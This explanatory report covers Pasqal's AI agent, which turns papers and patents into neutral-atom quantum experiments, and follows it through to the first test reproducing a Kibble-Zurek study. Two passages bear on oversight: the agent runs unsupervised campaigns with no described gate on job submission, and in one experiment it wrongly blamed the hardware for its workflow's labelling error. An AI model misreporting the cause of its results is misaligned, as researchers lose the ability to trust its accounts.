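# Pasqal's AI agent that writes and runs programs on quantum computers

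## What is the AI agent, and what does it mean to program this kind of quantum computer?

The Pasqal agent is an AI system that turns a scientific paper, a patent or a request in plain English into an experiment on a real quantum computer. It connects language models from the American company Anthropic to the software that controls the quantum processors of the French company Pasqal. *Lowering the implementation barrier of neutral-atom quantum computing with agentic workflows* (Dalyac, Dauphin and colleagues, 2026), a preprint dated 28 July, describes the system and reports three experiments with it. The agent did most of the engineering, but it also made two scientific mistakes that only the physicists working with it noticed.

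*Nature* covered the work in August. On 24 August, Zhang Jiaxin (张佳欣, 2026) reported the *Nature* story in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, in *AI智能体能自主生成并运行量子计算代码* (roughly, "AI agent can generate and run quantum-computing code on its own"). By Zhang's account, Pasqal's researchers had familiarised leading language models with the technical specifications of the company's machines to find out whether "vibe coding", programming by describing what one wants, would work on them too. The same day, the Polish portal Interia published Geekweek's *Rewolucja w kodowaniu. Agent AI programuje komputery kwantowe*, with a blurb asking whether humans were about to be sidelined. The Geekweek article said physicists still had to correct the agent's errors, and Zhang likewise wrote that people remained indispensable wherever the physics had to be right. An October article on AI in quantum laboratories,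 新智元's *全球17大顶级AI实验室大逃杀！惨遭集体翻车，GPT-5.6与Opus断层领先* (2026), put *Nature*'s August report first in its list of the year's events.

Only two of the three tests started from a paper about a physical phenomenon, although Zhang describes all three that way. The other started from one of Pasqal's own patent applications, and its subject was graph colouring, an optimisation problem in which linked points must receive different colours.

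Three of the four authors, Constantin Dalyac, Alexandre Dauphin and Loïc Henriet, work for Pasqal, which sells the machines that the agent ran on. Henriet is also one of the two people named on the patent application. Published accounts give him different titles because he changed jobs. The French research organisation CNRS called him chief executive when it reported the opening of a joint laboratory in November 2025, while Zhang calls him chief technology officer. Pasqal's *Loïc Henriet* lists him as chief technology officer and managing director and mentions his earlier spell as chief executive. Pasqal's *Leadership* page dates the arrival of the present chief executive, Wasiq Bokhari, to March 2026. The company was also preparing that summer to list its shares on the Nasdaq exchange, as The Quantum Insider's *Pasqal Announces Board of Directors Ahead of Nasdaq Listing* reported.

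The fourth author, Christophe Jurczak, is managing partner of the investment firm Quantonation, and Geekweek describes him as a co-founder of Pasqal. In Quantonation's *Agentic AI and the New Pace of Quantum Application Development* (2026), posted the day after the date on the preprint, he argued that value in quantum computing will move towards machines that agents can reach and operate easily, and he placed the Pasqal project within the "Quantonation ecosystem". All four authors therefore gain if readers believe that an agent makes these machines easy to use, which is a reason to treat their general claims about ease and access with care. There is less reason to doubt their account of the agent's failures, which they had no commercial motive to publish. They ran everything through standard cloud accounts that outside customers can open, so other groups can run the same experiments on the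 same hardware.

### Qubits, shots and two kinds of program

An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each of which is either 0 or 1. A qubit can be in a superposition of the two, described by one complex number for 0 and one for 1. The squared magnitude of each number is the probability of measuring the corresponding value. The state of $N$ qubits has one complex number for every possible string of $N$ zeros and ones, or $2^N$ in total, which is about a million for 20 qubits and about $10^{30}$ for 100.

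Each added qubit doubles the quantity of numbers in the description of the qubits' state. CNRS put this less exactly in its announcement, writing that each added qubit can double a quantum computer's power. Nobody can read out the numbers in the description, because measuring $N$ qubits yields only one string of $N$ zeros and ones, called a bitstring, and destroys the superposition. To learn about the probabilities, the experimenter has to run the program repeatedly. One run followed by one measurement of all the qubits is called a shot. The experimenter then computes an observable from the bitstrings, such as the average share of ones. With 300 shots, a share near one half has a statistical error of about three percentage points, and 2,000 shots reduce it to about one. Dalyac and colleagues took between 200 and 2,000 shots at a time.

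Most introductions to quantum programming describe gate-based programs, which are lists of separate operations on named qubits. The website *Quantum VibeCoding* has a short example in a format that will be familiar to anyone who has written ordinary code: H on qubit 0, CNOT on qubits 0 and 1, measure. The H gate puts qubit 0 into an equal superposition of 0 and 1. The CNOT gate flips qubit 1 if qubit 0 is 1. On a perfect machine, measurement then gives 00 half the time and 11 the other half.

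The Pasqal agent wrote analog programs, which contain no gates. The programmer chooses where the qubits sit and how a laser acting on them changes over a few microseconds. The qubits then evolve together continuously under the laser and the forces between them until they are measured. The programmer therefore needs to understand the physics of the device, which can be written as one formula.

### The energy function of a neutral-atom machine

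Pasqal's processors are neutral-atom quantum processing units (QPUs). A QPU is the part of the machine that holds and controls the qubits, and here each qubit is a single uncharged atom that lasers hold in place. The atom's ground state, its lowest-energy state, represents 0, and a Rydberg state represents 1. A Rydberg state is a highly excited state in which the atom's outer electron is far from the nucleus and the atom interacts strongly with nearby atoms in the same state. The chosen positions of the atoms make up the register.

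Physicists describe such a system by its energy function, or Hamiltonian, which also determines how the state changes from moment to moment. For these machines the standard form is

$$H(t)=\frac{\hbar\,\Omega(t)}{2}\sum_i \sigma^x_i\;-\;\hbar\,\delta(t)\sum_i n_i\;+\;\sum_{i<j}\frac{C_6}{r_{ij}^{6}}\,n_i n_j$$

Here $n_i$ is 1 if atom $i$ is in the Rydberg state and 0 if it is in the ground state, $\sigma^x_i$ is the operation that swaps those two states, $r_{ij}$ is the distance between atoms $i$ and $j$, $\hbar$ is Planck's constant divided by $2\pi$, and $C_6$ is a constant that depends on the Rydberg state in use.

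The term with $\Omega$ is the drive. $\Omega$, the Rabi frequency, measures how strongly the laser pushes atoms between the ground state and the Rydberg state. A lone atom under a laser at exactly the right frequency goes up to the Rydberg state and back once every $2\pi/\Omega$. On FC1, the Pasqal machine in Sherbrooke, Canada, $\Omega/2\pi = 2$ MHz at full drive, so one cycle takes half a microsecond.

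The term with $\delta$ determines how exciting an atom changes the total energy. The detuning $\delta$ is the laser's frequency minus the frequency that excites an isolated atom. If $\delta$ is positive, each atom in the Rydberg state lowers the total energy by $\hbar\delta$, so the lowest-energy arrangement tends to contain many excited atoms. If $\delta$ is negative, each excitation raises the total energy.

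In the last term, each pair of atoms that are both in the Rydberg state adds $C_6/r^6$ to the energy, where $r$ is the distance between them. Doubling the distance makes this contribution 64 times smaller.

A pair of atoms shows how the terms compete. With the drive off, the energy is 0 when neither atom is excited, $-\hbar\delta$ when one is, and $V-2\hbar\delta$ when both are, where $V$ is their interaction energy. When $\delta$ is negative, the lowest of these is 0, so both atoms stay in the ground state. When $\delta$ is positive and $\hbar\delta$ is smaller than $V$, the lowest energy has exactly one atom excited. Turning the drive on lets the atoms change state. If $\delta$ then rises slowly from a negative value to a positive one in this range, the pair stays in its lowest-energy state and ends in an equal superposition of 01 and 10. The distance between the atoms and the timing of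 the sweep produce this arrangement, without any instruction that singles out either atom. The Pasqal agent's simulations of magnets use the same kind of slow sweep with many more atoms.

A program for the machine, called a pulse sequence, consists of a register and two curves over time, $\Omega(t)$ and $\delta(t)$. The laser normally acts on all atoms alike, so the differences between problems have to be encoded in the arrangement of the atoms or the shape of the curves. Each device also has limits. Dalyac and colleagues list a maximum number of atoms, a minimum spacing between them, caps on $\Omega$ and on the range of $\delta$, finite speeds at which the laser settings can change, and a maximum duration for the sequence. These limits differ between machines and change when engineers upgrade the hardware.

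### The blockade radius

If two atoms are close enough, the interaction cost is larger than anything the drive can supply, and an atom already in the Rydberg state keeps its neighbour out of it. The distance at which this begins is the blockade radius $R_b$, where the interaction energy equals the drive:

$$\frac{C_6}{R_b^{6}}=\hbar\,\Omega \qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad R_b=\left(\frac{C_6}{\hbar\,\Omega}\right)^{1/6}$$

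The interaction weakens continuously but steeply around $R_b$, because it falls with the sixth power of distance. It is almost four times the drive at $0.8R_b$ and a third of the drive at $1.2R_b$.

Atoms on FC1 must be at least 5 micrometres apart. Dalyac and colleagues give the ratio of blockade radius to spacing, $R_b/a$, as 1.28 at that distance and full drive, so $R_b$ is 6.4 micrometres. In a straight row of atoms at this spacing, the interaction between neighbours is 4.4 times as strong as the drive, while the interaction between atoms two places apart is only 0.07 times as strong. Each excited atom therefore blocks the atoms on either side of it but barely affects the next ones.

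A programmer who wants a larger radius has to weaken the drive a great deal, because the radius varies inversely with the sixth root of $\Omega$. Doubling $\Omega$ shrinks the radius by only 11 per cent, and halving the radius would take 64 times the drive. For a ratio of 2.16 at the same spacing, the preprint gives $\Omega/2\pi = 0.087$ MHz, a drive 23 times weaker for a radius 69 per cent larger. A weaker drive also slows the experiment. At 0.087 MHz a lone atom needs 11.5 microseconds for one cycle, but a sequence on FC1 can last at most 6 microseconds. Much of the skill in programming these machines therefore lies in finding a setting where both the radius and the speed are tolerable.

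### Simulating one quantum system with another

The formula above closely resembles the Ising model, a standard model of magnetism that was familiar long before neutral-atom computers existed. An atom in the ground state corresponds to a tiny magnet pointing down, and an atom in the Rydberg state to one pointing up. The drive corresponds to a magnetic field across the magnets' axis, the detuning to a field along it, and the energy $C_6/r^6$ to the interaction between magnets. Under the right pulse sequence, an array of atoms behaves like a collection of these magnets, so physicists can study the collection's behavior by measuring the atoms instead of calculating it.

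This is quantum simulation, which means making a controllable quantum system behave like another one to learn about the other. CNRS traces the idea of the quantum computer to a suggestion by the physicist Richard Feynman in the 1980s. Quantum simulation is appealing because the $2^N$ numbers soon exceed any ordinary computer's memory as $N$ grows. Classical computers can still approximate many systems well, so a large array does not automatically outperform them. The hard cases are those where the approximations also fail.

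In August 2026, Pasqal published an analog simulation of a two-dimensional magnet with 256 atoms, which Dauphin co-authored. Opinions Libres' *Actualités quantiques d'août 2026* (2026) ranked it with the best work on simulations that are hard to do on classical computers. The simulation used a different force between the atoms, the XY interaction, which Dalyac and colleagues list as not yet available on the public machines. The agent had to work with the formula above instead.

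Zhang gives catalysts and materials with special magnetic properties as examples of what a quantum computer might simulate. The magnetic materials are a much better example for the analog machines here. An analog device can directly imitate only systems whose energy function it can reproduce, and the electrons in a catalyst have a different one. Gate-based machines are more flexible in principle because they can build up another system's evolution from many small operations, but this requires very long programs. Physicists are pursuing both approaches, and a September 2025 article listed on Quanta Magazine's *What's up in Quantum computing* page presents them as a race.

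Two of the agent's three experiments simulated magnetic order. The third used the blockade for graph colouring instead. If each atom represents a point of the graph, and atoms for linked points lie within $R_b$ of each other, then the excited atoms should include no linked pair, so their points can all take the same colour.

### Agents and vibe coding

An agent is a language model that has tools, such as a command line, a simulator or a connection to a quantum computer, and takes many steps towards a goal, reading the result of each step before choosing the next. A language model without tools can write a pulse sequence, but a person then has to run the code and give the model any error messages. If an agent's job fails, the agent can read the error log itself and try again. The Pasqal agent runs in Claude Code, Anthropic's program for this kind of work, with the models Opus 4.8 and Fable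 5. It simulates every program on an ordinary computer before sending it to a QPU.

Vibe coding means describing in ordinary language what a program should do and letting an AI write, run and correct it. *Vibe coding for science*, a May 2026 feature in *Nature* (Jones, 2026), gives the example of Zeke Hausfather, a climate researcher and competent coder who used AI to make a striking temperature graphic that he had no idea how to produce himself. The term suggests a relaxed attitude in which the user looks at the result, asks for changes, and may never read the code.

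That attitude suits a graphic better than a quantum experiment. Hausfather could look at his chart and see whether it was the one he wanted. But a neutral-atom program with a mistake still returns bitstrings, and the curve computed from their averages may look reasonable. The user has to know what the right answer could look like, or at least which quantity would reveal a wrong one. "Vibe coding" is a fair description of how people instructed the Pasqal agent, in sentences instead of code, but it understates the checking. Dalyac and colleagues describe an "agentic workflow", in which the researcher can inspect, change or approve a written specification of the experiment before anything runs.

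### The implementation barrier

For years the scarce thing in quantum computing was the hardware, and mostly the groups that built a machine were the ones that used it. Cloud access has changed that. What remains, according to Dalyac and colleagues, is an "implementation barrier", the work that lies between a published idea and a run on a machine. They name five kinds of expertise that it demands: quantum physics, software engineering, numerical simulation, cloud computing and hardware characterisation (knowing how a particular device really behaves). On a neutral-atom machine the work goes roughly like this:

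- Someone has to extract the procedure from the source. Theorists often state their results as ratios, such as $R_b/a$ or $\delta/\Omega$, and leave out much of what an experimenter needs. A patent may describe a method without saying how to carry it out on any existing device.
- The ratios have to become micrometres, megahertz and microseconds within the limits of one machine. The choices interact. The spacing and the desired $R_b/a$ fix $\Omega$, $\Omega$ and the desired $\delta/\Omega$ fix the detuning, and the time available may then be too short.
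- Before spending machine time, a careful experimenter simulates the program on an ordinary computer, with and without the device's noise. Beyond a few dozen atoms an exact simulation becomes impractical, so this calls for approximate methods and some sense of when to trust them.
- The job then goes through a cloud service with its own software, queues and rules, on a machine that may be down for maintenance that day.
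- The measurements come back noisy. The experimenter must decide whether a surprising result comes from the physics, the hardware or a bug in the analysis.

These steps are understood, and software exists for most of them, but few people can do them all. According to Zhang, Henriet says that translating a material into a quantum program usually takes a team that knows both materials physics and quantum computing. In Quantonation's post, Jurczak says that "a few hundred specialist teams" can use these machines today, but he does not say where the number comes from.

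Dalyac and colleagues say that implementing an idea often takes more effort than coming up with it, and that many workable proposals go untried for this reason. This is plausible, and they have experience running such machines, but they did not measure the effort by timing a team of specialists on the same three tasks. Their argument for using an agent depends less on exactly how much effort implementation takes. If the main difficulty is carrying a task across five fields, a system with a working knowledge of all five could help a great deal, even if it knows less about each than a specialist does.

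## How does the agent turn a paper into a run on a quantum computer?

The Pasqal agent uses two general-purpose language models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. Instructions and code connect them to software that Pasqal had already written. Anthropic has since released Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, so the three experiments show what the models of mid-2026 could do.

Three pieces of Pasqal software existed before the agent. *Pulser* (Silvério, Grijalva and colleagues, 2022) introduced a Python library for writing registers and pulse sequences. *Efficient Emulation of Neutral Atom Quantum Hardware* (Bidzhiev, Grava and colleagues, 2025) added emu-mps, an emulator, which simulates the QPU on an ordinary computer. The Pasqal Cloud SDK (software development kit) lets a program send jobs to the machines and retrieve their specifications, calibration data and noise models. The sample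 code in Pasqal's *Getting Started* fetches the specifications of FC1, builds a 25-atom register and runs a pulse on it. Replacing one component of that code sends the same sequence to an emulator instead, which uses no time on the quantum computer.

Language models could already work with this software. In *QOuLiPo* (May 2026), Jurczak reported that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had used only a command line, Python and file access to write and submit programs that ran graphs of literary texts on FC1. Dalyac and colleagues added a fixed division of the work into six skills, a shared file that connects them, and a standard way to compare measurements with simulated noise. A skill is a packaged set of instructions and code that an agent calls for one stage of the work. In Harvard's collection for its researchers, each skill consists of a file that Claude reads and a description for the human user.

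### From the source to a pulse sequence

The agent starts with `paper_to_spec`, which takes a publication, a patent, a technical report or a plain description of a goal. It produces `experiment_spec.json`, a file that lists the experiment's physical parameters, the observables to compute and the constraints. JSON is a text format that both people and programs can read.

Dalyac and colleagues do not show one of these files, so the sketch below is an illustration. It is modelled on a 36-atom test that Dalyac, Julià-Farré and colleagues ran on three Pasqal machines (*Noise-aware emulation and cross-device validation of neutral atom analog quantum processing units*, 2026).

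```json
{
  "source": "annealing test on a square array",
  "device": "FC1",
  "register": {"rows": 6, "columns": 6, "spacing_um": 7.2},
  "drive": {"omega_max_MHz": 1.98, "rise_us": 1.0,
            "hold_us": 1.0, "fall_us": 3.0},
  "detuning": {"start_MHz": -3.0, "end_MHz": 1.9},
  "observables": ["staggered_magnetisation"],
  "shots": 300,
  "constraints": {"min_spacing_um": 5, "omega_cap_MHz": 2,
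                  "max_duration_us": 6},
  "deviations_from_source": []
}
```

Here the drive rises for one microsecond, stays constant for another while the detuning sweeps from negative to positive, and then falls to zero. The atoms should end up close to a checkerboard pattern, with every other atom excited. The staggered magnetisation measures how close they come. It is the absolute difference between the numbers of excited atoms on the black and white squares in each shot, divided by 18 (half the number of atoms) and averaged over all shots. Its value is 1 for a perfect checkerboard.

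A researcher can check this file without reading any code to see which observable the agent has chosen and whether the settings respect the machine's limits. Comparing the settings with those limits can also catch mistakes in units. For example, a code sample in the slides of Jurczak (2026), in *Crushing the Barrier to Entry*, sets the Rabi frequency to 2π × 3.3 radians per microsecond. That is 3.3 MHz, above FC1's cap of 2 MHz. The standard pulse in his literary project had 3.3 radians per microsecond, or about 0.5 MHz, so the extra 2π on the slide is probably a slip.

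The next skill, `spec_to_sequence`, turns the specification into a Pulser program. It also provides a function, `build_sequence`, that every later stage uses to get the pulse sequence. A change to the specification file therefore reaches all of them, and nobody has to edit several scripts by hand. For example, if a researcher increases the spacing in the sketch from 7.2 to 8 micrometres, the interaction between neighbours falls by almost half, the next simulation predicts a different degree of order, and the analysis compares the measurements with that new prediction.

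Mistakes spread in the same way. If `paper_to_spec` takes a wrong ratio from a paper, the emulator and the QPU both run the wrong experiment, and their results can still match.

### The check before hardware

Simulation takes up most of the computing time in this kind of work. In Jurczak's literary project, only 114 of about 3,660 hours of cloud computing were spent on the quantum processor.

The Pasqal agent first tests a finished sequence with `validate_emu`, which runs it through emu-mps without noise, to predict the result on a perfect machine, and then with noise parameters for the chosen device. A signal that is clear in the noiseless simulation but disappears in the noisy one is not worth machine time. Dalyac and colleagues intended this skill especially for people who can write Pulser programs but may not know the hardware's subtleties.

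`noise_emulate` then simulates the sequence in more detail on a local graphics processor. The five-skill version that Jurczak showed to investors on 2 July had no such stage. The skill makes one noiseless run and forty noisy ones, and it fetches the noise model from the device when it starts, so the simulation reflects the machine's present condition. Each noisy run, or trajectory, has its own random draw of imperfections. Dalyac, Julià-Farré and colleagues give typical values for FC1:

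- Heat moves each atom about 0.22 micrometres from its intended position along each direction of the plane. For two atoms 5 micrometres apart, this typically changes the interaction by more than a third from shot to shot, because a small relative error in distance has six times the effect on the interaction.
- About 1.8 per cent of atoms start in a state that the laser cannot excite.
- The measurement records about 7 per cent of Rydberg atoms as ground-state atoms, and about 1 per cent of ground-state atoms as Rydberg atoms.

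The forty trajectories give forty values of each observable, and the spread of these values sets the range in which real data should fall. The spread is used rather than the statistical error of the average because that error shrinks toward zero as the number of trajectories grows, while the real machine's fluctuations do not. Forty is a small sample for finding the edges of a range. Dalyac, Julià-Farré and colleagues generally used a hundred trajectories and took the middle 95 per cent. With forty, each edge of such a range would depend on one or two trajectories.

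`noise_emulate` also widens the range to allow for errors in calibration, which means measuring a device's current properties and adjusting its controls to match. A calibration error stays the same from shot to shot, so averaging does not remove it. Typical calibration errors on FC1 are 1 per cent for the Rabi frequency and 0.1 MHz for the detuning, but the real error can be larger. In one test, the share of excited atoms on FC1 rose higher at early times than the noise model predicted, and a hidden detuning error of −0.2 MHz would explain the difference. Dalyac, Julià-Farré and colleagues checked this explanation by adding 0.67 MHz to the detuning. The simulation correctly predicted a large drop in the share of excited atoms, and the measurements again lay slightly above the prediction, as expected if the hidden error was still present.

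An allowance based on the typical figures could therefore be too narrow on a given day. As Dalyac and colleagues describe it, the allowance also covers only the Rabi frequency and the detuning, but distances between atoms can be off by about 1 per cent, which shifts the interactions by about 6 per cent. In Quantonation's post, Jurczak praised Pasqal's calibration and noise models but said they could be improved.

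The noise model has solid experimental support for moderate numbers of atoms. With parameters from FC1 alone, it reproduced most of the measurements on FC1, on SA1 in Saudi Arabia and on Ruby, a third machine in France. These tests all used 36 atoms, few enough to simulate classically as a reference.

### Why an ordinary computer can simulate so many atoms

An exact simulation of $N$ qubits has to store $2^N$ numbers. Bidzhiev and colleagues put the limit at about 27 qubits on a graphics processor with 40 gigabytes of memory. At 36 atoms, the numbers alone would take up 1.1 terabytes, and the agent's experiments used up to 100 atoms.

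Emu-mps replaces the full list with a matrix product state. It arranges the atoms in a line and gives each atom two matrices, one for the value 0 and one for the value 1. To find the number that belongs to a particular bitstring, the program picks the matching matrix for each atom and multiplies them in order:

$$c_{i_1 i_2 \ldots i_N}=A^{(1)}_{i_1}A^{(2)}_{i_2}\cdots A^{(N)}_{i_N}$$

If no matrix has more than $\chi$ rows or columns, storing the whole state takes at most about $2N\chi^2$ numbers. For 36 atoms and $\chi=128$, that is 1.2 million numbers instead of 69 billion.

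The saving depends on entanglement, the quantum correlation that prevents one part of a system from being described separately from the rest. The more entanglement between the two sides of any cut through the line, the larger $\chi$ has to be. A program starts with all atoms in the ground state, where they have no entanglement, so $\chi=1$ is enough. A slow sweep towards a regular pattern creates only moderate entanglement. For the 36-atom checkerboard, Dalyac, Julià-Farré and colleagues found that doubling $\chi$ from 128 to 256 changed the staggered magnetisation by less than half a per cent, although an exact description would need a $\chi$ of about 262,000.

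The method becomes inaccurate when there is more entanglement than the matrices can represent. This happens quickly after a sudden change in the laser settings. In one such test with strong interactions, the simulated correlations between neighbouring atoms were not fully reliable after about a microsecond, even with $\chi=512$. The average number of excited atoms was still accurate, so a simulation can be accurate enough for one observable but not for another. Two-dimensional arrays are harder to simulate because some atoms that are neighbours in the plane end up far apart on the line.

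Slow sweeps also eventually become hard to simulate as the number of atoms grows. Jurczak cites an estimate that the computation required starts to grow exponentially at around 100 to 150 atoms, and several of his own large simulations reached the limit on $\chi$. The emulator still returns numbers when this happens. The usual test is to raise $\chi$ and see whether the answer changes, but Dalyac and colleagues do not mention it in their description of the skills. For the agent's two-dimensional magnet, they plot a simulated range for the 49-atom version but not for the 100-atom one.

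### From submission to result

`qpu_submit` sends the sequence to the quantum computer through the cloud SDK. It can first run a short calibration to measure the device's current operating point and use the results to update the experiment's parameters and the noise model.

When the job has finished, `harvest_and_analyze` retrieves the bitstrings, applies the corrections that the device reports, and computes the observables. It compares them with the noiseless prediction and with the range from `noise_emulate`. The correction for misread atoms is simple for an average. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of ground-state atoms look excited and a fraction $\varepsilon'$ of excited atoms look unexcited, a true average $n$ appears as

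$$\tilde n=(1-\varepsilon-\varepsilon')\,n+\varepsilon$$

With FC1's typical values of 1 and 7 per cent, a true average of 0.50 appears as 0.47, and solving the equation for $n$ recovers 0.50.

No such formula can correct an individual bitstring. If a shot has 50 excited atoms, the chance that all 50 will be measured as excited is less than 3 per cent. This matters little for a simulated magnet, where averages are enough, but much more for graph colouring, where the answer is itself a bitstring.

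### What the agent did by itself

Once it had a task, the agent read the source, fetched the quantum computer's limits, judged what was feasible, wrote the code, ran the simulations, submitted the jobs and processed the data. It also recovered from failed jobs and a paused QPU, and ran campaigns lasting several hours without supervision. The researchers chose the sources and goals, redirected the agent when its plan was poor, and interpreted the results.

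It is less clear how closely the researchers controlled the steps in between. According to Jurczak's slides, a "human approves at each gate." The preprint describes looser control, in which the researcher can approve the specification and use the simulations to help decide whether to submit a job. It does not describe anything that would stop the agent from submitting a job without permission. In the graph-colouring experiment, each round's program depended on the previous round's measurements, so approving every program would have meant interrupting the run between rounds.

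The workflow also saves the researchers' advice for later experiments, so they do not have to repeat it. But this makes it harder to tell how much the agent contributes on its own, because good performance on a new task may partly reflect advice from an earlier one.

Emulation can catch some of the agent's mistakes, such as a sweep that is too fast for the intended pattern to form, a spacing that leaves neighbours outside the blockade radius, or a signal too weak to survive the noise. But it cannot establish that the agent is measuring the right quantity. In the second experiment, the agent chose an observable that could not identify the phase of matter in question. The emulator can still compute a range for an unsuitable observable, and the data will fall inside it if the machine is working properly. Jurczak describes a similar failure, in which an agent relied on the number of excited atoms,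 which was right even though none of the arrangements was a valid answer.

Comparing a result with a simulation also does not show why the two differ. A result could fall outside the range because of the hardware, the noise model or the analysis code. In the third experiment, a labelling error in the workflow made valid measurements look wrong, and the agent attributed the discrepancy to the quantum computer.

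### What other groups can obtain

Pulser, emu-mps and Pasqal's package for sending jobs to its cloud are open source. The six skills do not appear to be public. The preprint describes what each one does, but it doesn't link to them and has no code-availability statement. Jurczak's slides mention a runbook and a Pulser template for one 25-atom example, which anyone with a Pasqal Cloud account can rerun in about three minutes of machine time. Other groups could write their own skills from the published descriptions, but different instructions might change the results.

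Dalyac and colleagues suggest that future papers could come with executable specifications, so that other researchers can repeat an experiment as machines change. Their preprint does not include the specification files for its three experiments.

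## Could the agent repeat a known experiment?

Dalyac and colleagues first gave the agent an experiment with a known result. Keesling, Omran and colleagues had described it in *Quantum Kibble-Zurek mechanism and critical dynamics on a programmable Rydberg simulator* (2018), which *Nature* published in 2019. A Harvard laboratory had run the experiment on its own apparatus, with rubidium atoms and the same energy function as Pasqal's processors.

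### What the Harvard physicists measured

They placed 51 atoms in a straight, evenly spaced row, all in the ground state. Over one microsecond they turned on the laser at a negative detuning, where the atoms stay unexcited. They then raised the detuning at a constant rate to a positive value, turned the laser off and photographed the row. The traps push out atoms in the Rydberg state, so each excited atom appears as a gap in the photograph.

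At a large enough positive detuning, the lowest-energy arrangement has as many excited atoms as the blockade allows, in a repeating pattern. *Many-Body Physics with Rydberg Atoms* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives three such patterns: Z2 order, with every second atom excited (101010…), Z3 order, with every third (100100…), and Z4 order, with every fourth (10001000…). The number in the name is also the number of positions the pattern can take. In Z2 order, for example, the excited atoms can be on the odd sites or the even ones.

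The ratio of blockade radius to spacing, $R_b/a$, determines which pattern forms. The same laboratory had already prepared all three patterns, as Bernien, Schwartz and colleagues reported in *Probing many-body dynamics on a 51-atom quantum simulator* (2017). They kept the drive at 2 MHz and reduced the spacing from 5.74 micrometres for Z2 to 3.57 for Z3 and 2.87 for Z4.

The later experiment measured how the speed of the sweep affects the pattern. Different stretches of the row can settle into different versions of the pattern, and a defect forms where two versions meet, such as two neighbouring atoms that are both in the ground state. The Kibble-Zurek mechanism relates the number of defects to the speed of the sweep. As the detuning approaches $\delta_c$, the value at which the order sets in, the atoms respond more and more slowly to changes in the laser. Eventually they can't keep up with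 the sweep, and the ordered stretches stop growing.

For Z2 order the prediction takes only a few steps. Near $\delta_c$, both the response time and the typical length of the ordered stretches in the lowest-energy state grow in proportion to $1/|\delta-\delta_c|$. If the detuning rises at rate $s$, the time left before it reaches $\delta_c$ is $|\delta-\delta_c|/s$. The atoms fall behind when these two times are equal, which happens at a distance $|\delta-\delta_c|\propto\sqrt{s}$ from the transition. The length at that moment, the correlation length $\xi$, is therefore

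$$\xi\propto s^{-\mu},\qquad \mu=\tfrac12$$

A sweep four times slower should double the length. A cruder theory, which replaces each atom's neighbours with their average, gives $\mu$ as one third, so the length grows by a factor of only 1.6.

Keesling and colleagues measured $\mu=0.50\pm0.03$ for Z2. They described this as the first experimental confirmation of the quantum version of the mechanism in an isolated system where the cruder theory fails. For Z3 they found about 0.38, which was new information about a transition whose nature theorists had not settled in three decades of study. For Z4 they found about 0.25, but had no full theory to compare it with.

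### A request that the machine could not meet

The researchers knew that FC1 could produce Z2 order but not the other two. They asked for Z3 anyway to see whether the agent would notice. In the prompt, they told it to read the paper, adapt the Z3 procedure to FC1, test it in emulation and propose a plan for the quantum computer if the test succeeded.

The agent took the relevant range of $R_b/a$ from the paper, 2.16 to 2.43, and fetched FC1's current limits. At the minimum spacing of 5 micrometres and full drive, FC1 reaches only 1.28. The atoms cannot move closer, and the blockade radius varies inversely with the sixth root of the drive, so a ratio of 2.16 requires

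$$\frac{\Omega}{2\pi}=\frac{2\ \text{MHz}}{(2.16/1.28)^6}=\frac{2\ \text{MHz}}{23.1}\approx0.087\ \text{MHz}$$

One Rabi cycle then takes 11.5 microseconds, but a whole sequence on FC1 can last at most 6 microseconds. The same calculation for Z4, with a ratio of 3, gives a drive 166 times weaker than the maximum.

| Order | Pattern | $R_b/a$ | Drive needed at 5 µm | One Rabi cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
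| Z2 | 101010… | 1.28 | 2 MHz | 0.5 µs |
| Z3 | 100100… | 2.16 | 0.087 MHz | 11.5 µs |
| Z4 | 10001000… | 3.0 | 0.012 MHz | 83 µs |

A useful sweep would need far more time than one cycle. Harvard's slowest Z3 sweep took a little under 2 microseconds, plus 1 microsecond to turn on the laser. If the drive there was about 2 MHz, as it had been in 2017, the equivalent sweep on FC1 would last around 60 microseconds. Switching to SA1, the larger machine in Saudi Arabia, would not have helped, because Pasqal's *QPUs* lists the same minimum spacing and maximum duration for both. The Harvard machine could hold its atoms closer together and used a higher Rydberg state, which gave a blockade radius of about 9 micrometres at 2 MHz, compared with 6.4 micrometres on FC1.

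The agent concluded that Z3 was out of reach and Z4 even more so. It added, without being asked about Z2, that Z2 would work at full drive and that the paper's slowest Z2 sweep would fit into 6 microseconds.

The agent's reasoning, as the preprint reports it, contains an error. It lists both the Rabi cycle and the interaction time of nearest neighbours as too long for the sequence. The nearest-neighbour interaction depends on the spacing, not on the drive, and at 5 micrometres its strength is about 8.8 MHz, which corresponds to 0.11 microseconds and fits easily. The interaction between atoms two places apart is 64 times weaker, at about 0.14 MHz, and corresponds to 7.3 microseconds, which is too long. Z3 depends on this weaker interaction because an excited atom has to block its second neighbours as well as its first. The error may come from the agent or from the write-up, but the conclusion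 is correct either way.

The problem was also fairly easy to catch, because the prompt told the agent to document anything it could not reproduce faithfully on FC1 and to judge whether the essential physics was preserved. Dalyac and colleagues report only one attempt, so we can't tell how often the agent would catch such a problem, or whether it would catch it if the prompt simply assumed Z3 was possible.

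### Z2 order on two machines

The researchers then directed the agent to Z2. In its noisy simulation, 80 per cent of the signal survived the noise, and the order parameter reached 71 per cent of its ideal value. The order parameter was the density-density correlator from the 2018 paper:

$$G(r)=\frac{1}{N_r}\sum_i\Big(\overline{n_i\,n_{i+r}}-\overline{n_i}\cdot\overline{n_{i+r}}\Big)$$

Here $n_i$ is again 1 for an excited atom and 0 otherwise, a bar marks an average over all shots, and $N_r$ is the number of pairs of atoms $r$ places apart. $G(r)$ is positive if atoms at that distance tend to be excited in the same shots, and negative if they tend to be excited in different ones.

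A ring of four atoms might give 1010 in half the shots and 0101 in the other half. Each atom is excited half the time, so the product of two averages is always 0.25. Neighbours are never excited together, so $G(1)=0-0.25=-0.25$. Atoms two places apart are excited together in half the shots, so $G(2)=0.5-0.25=+0.25$. If each atom were excited independently half the time, both values would be zero. They would also be zero if every shot gave 1010, despite the perfect order, because no atom's state would vary from shot to shot.

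In a long row with defects, $G(r)$ still alternates in sign, but its magnitude shrinks roughly as $e^{-r/\xi}$. A fit to this decay gives the correlation length $\xi$. If atoms are misread independently of one another, the errors reduce every value of $G(r)$ by the same proportion, about 15 per cent at FC1's typical error rates, and leave $\xi$ unchanged.

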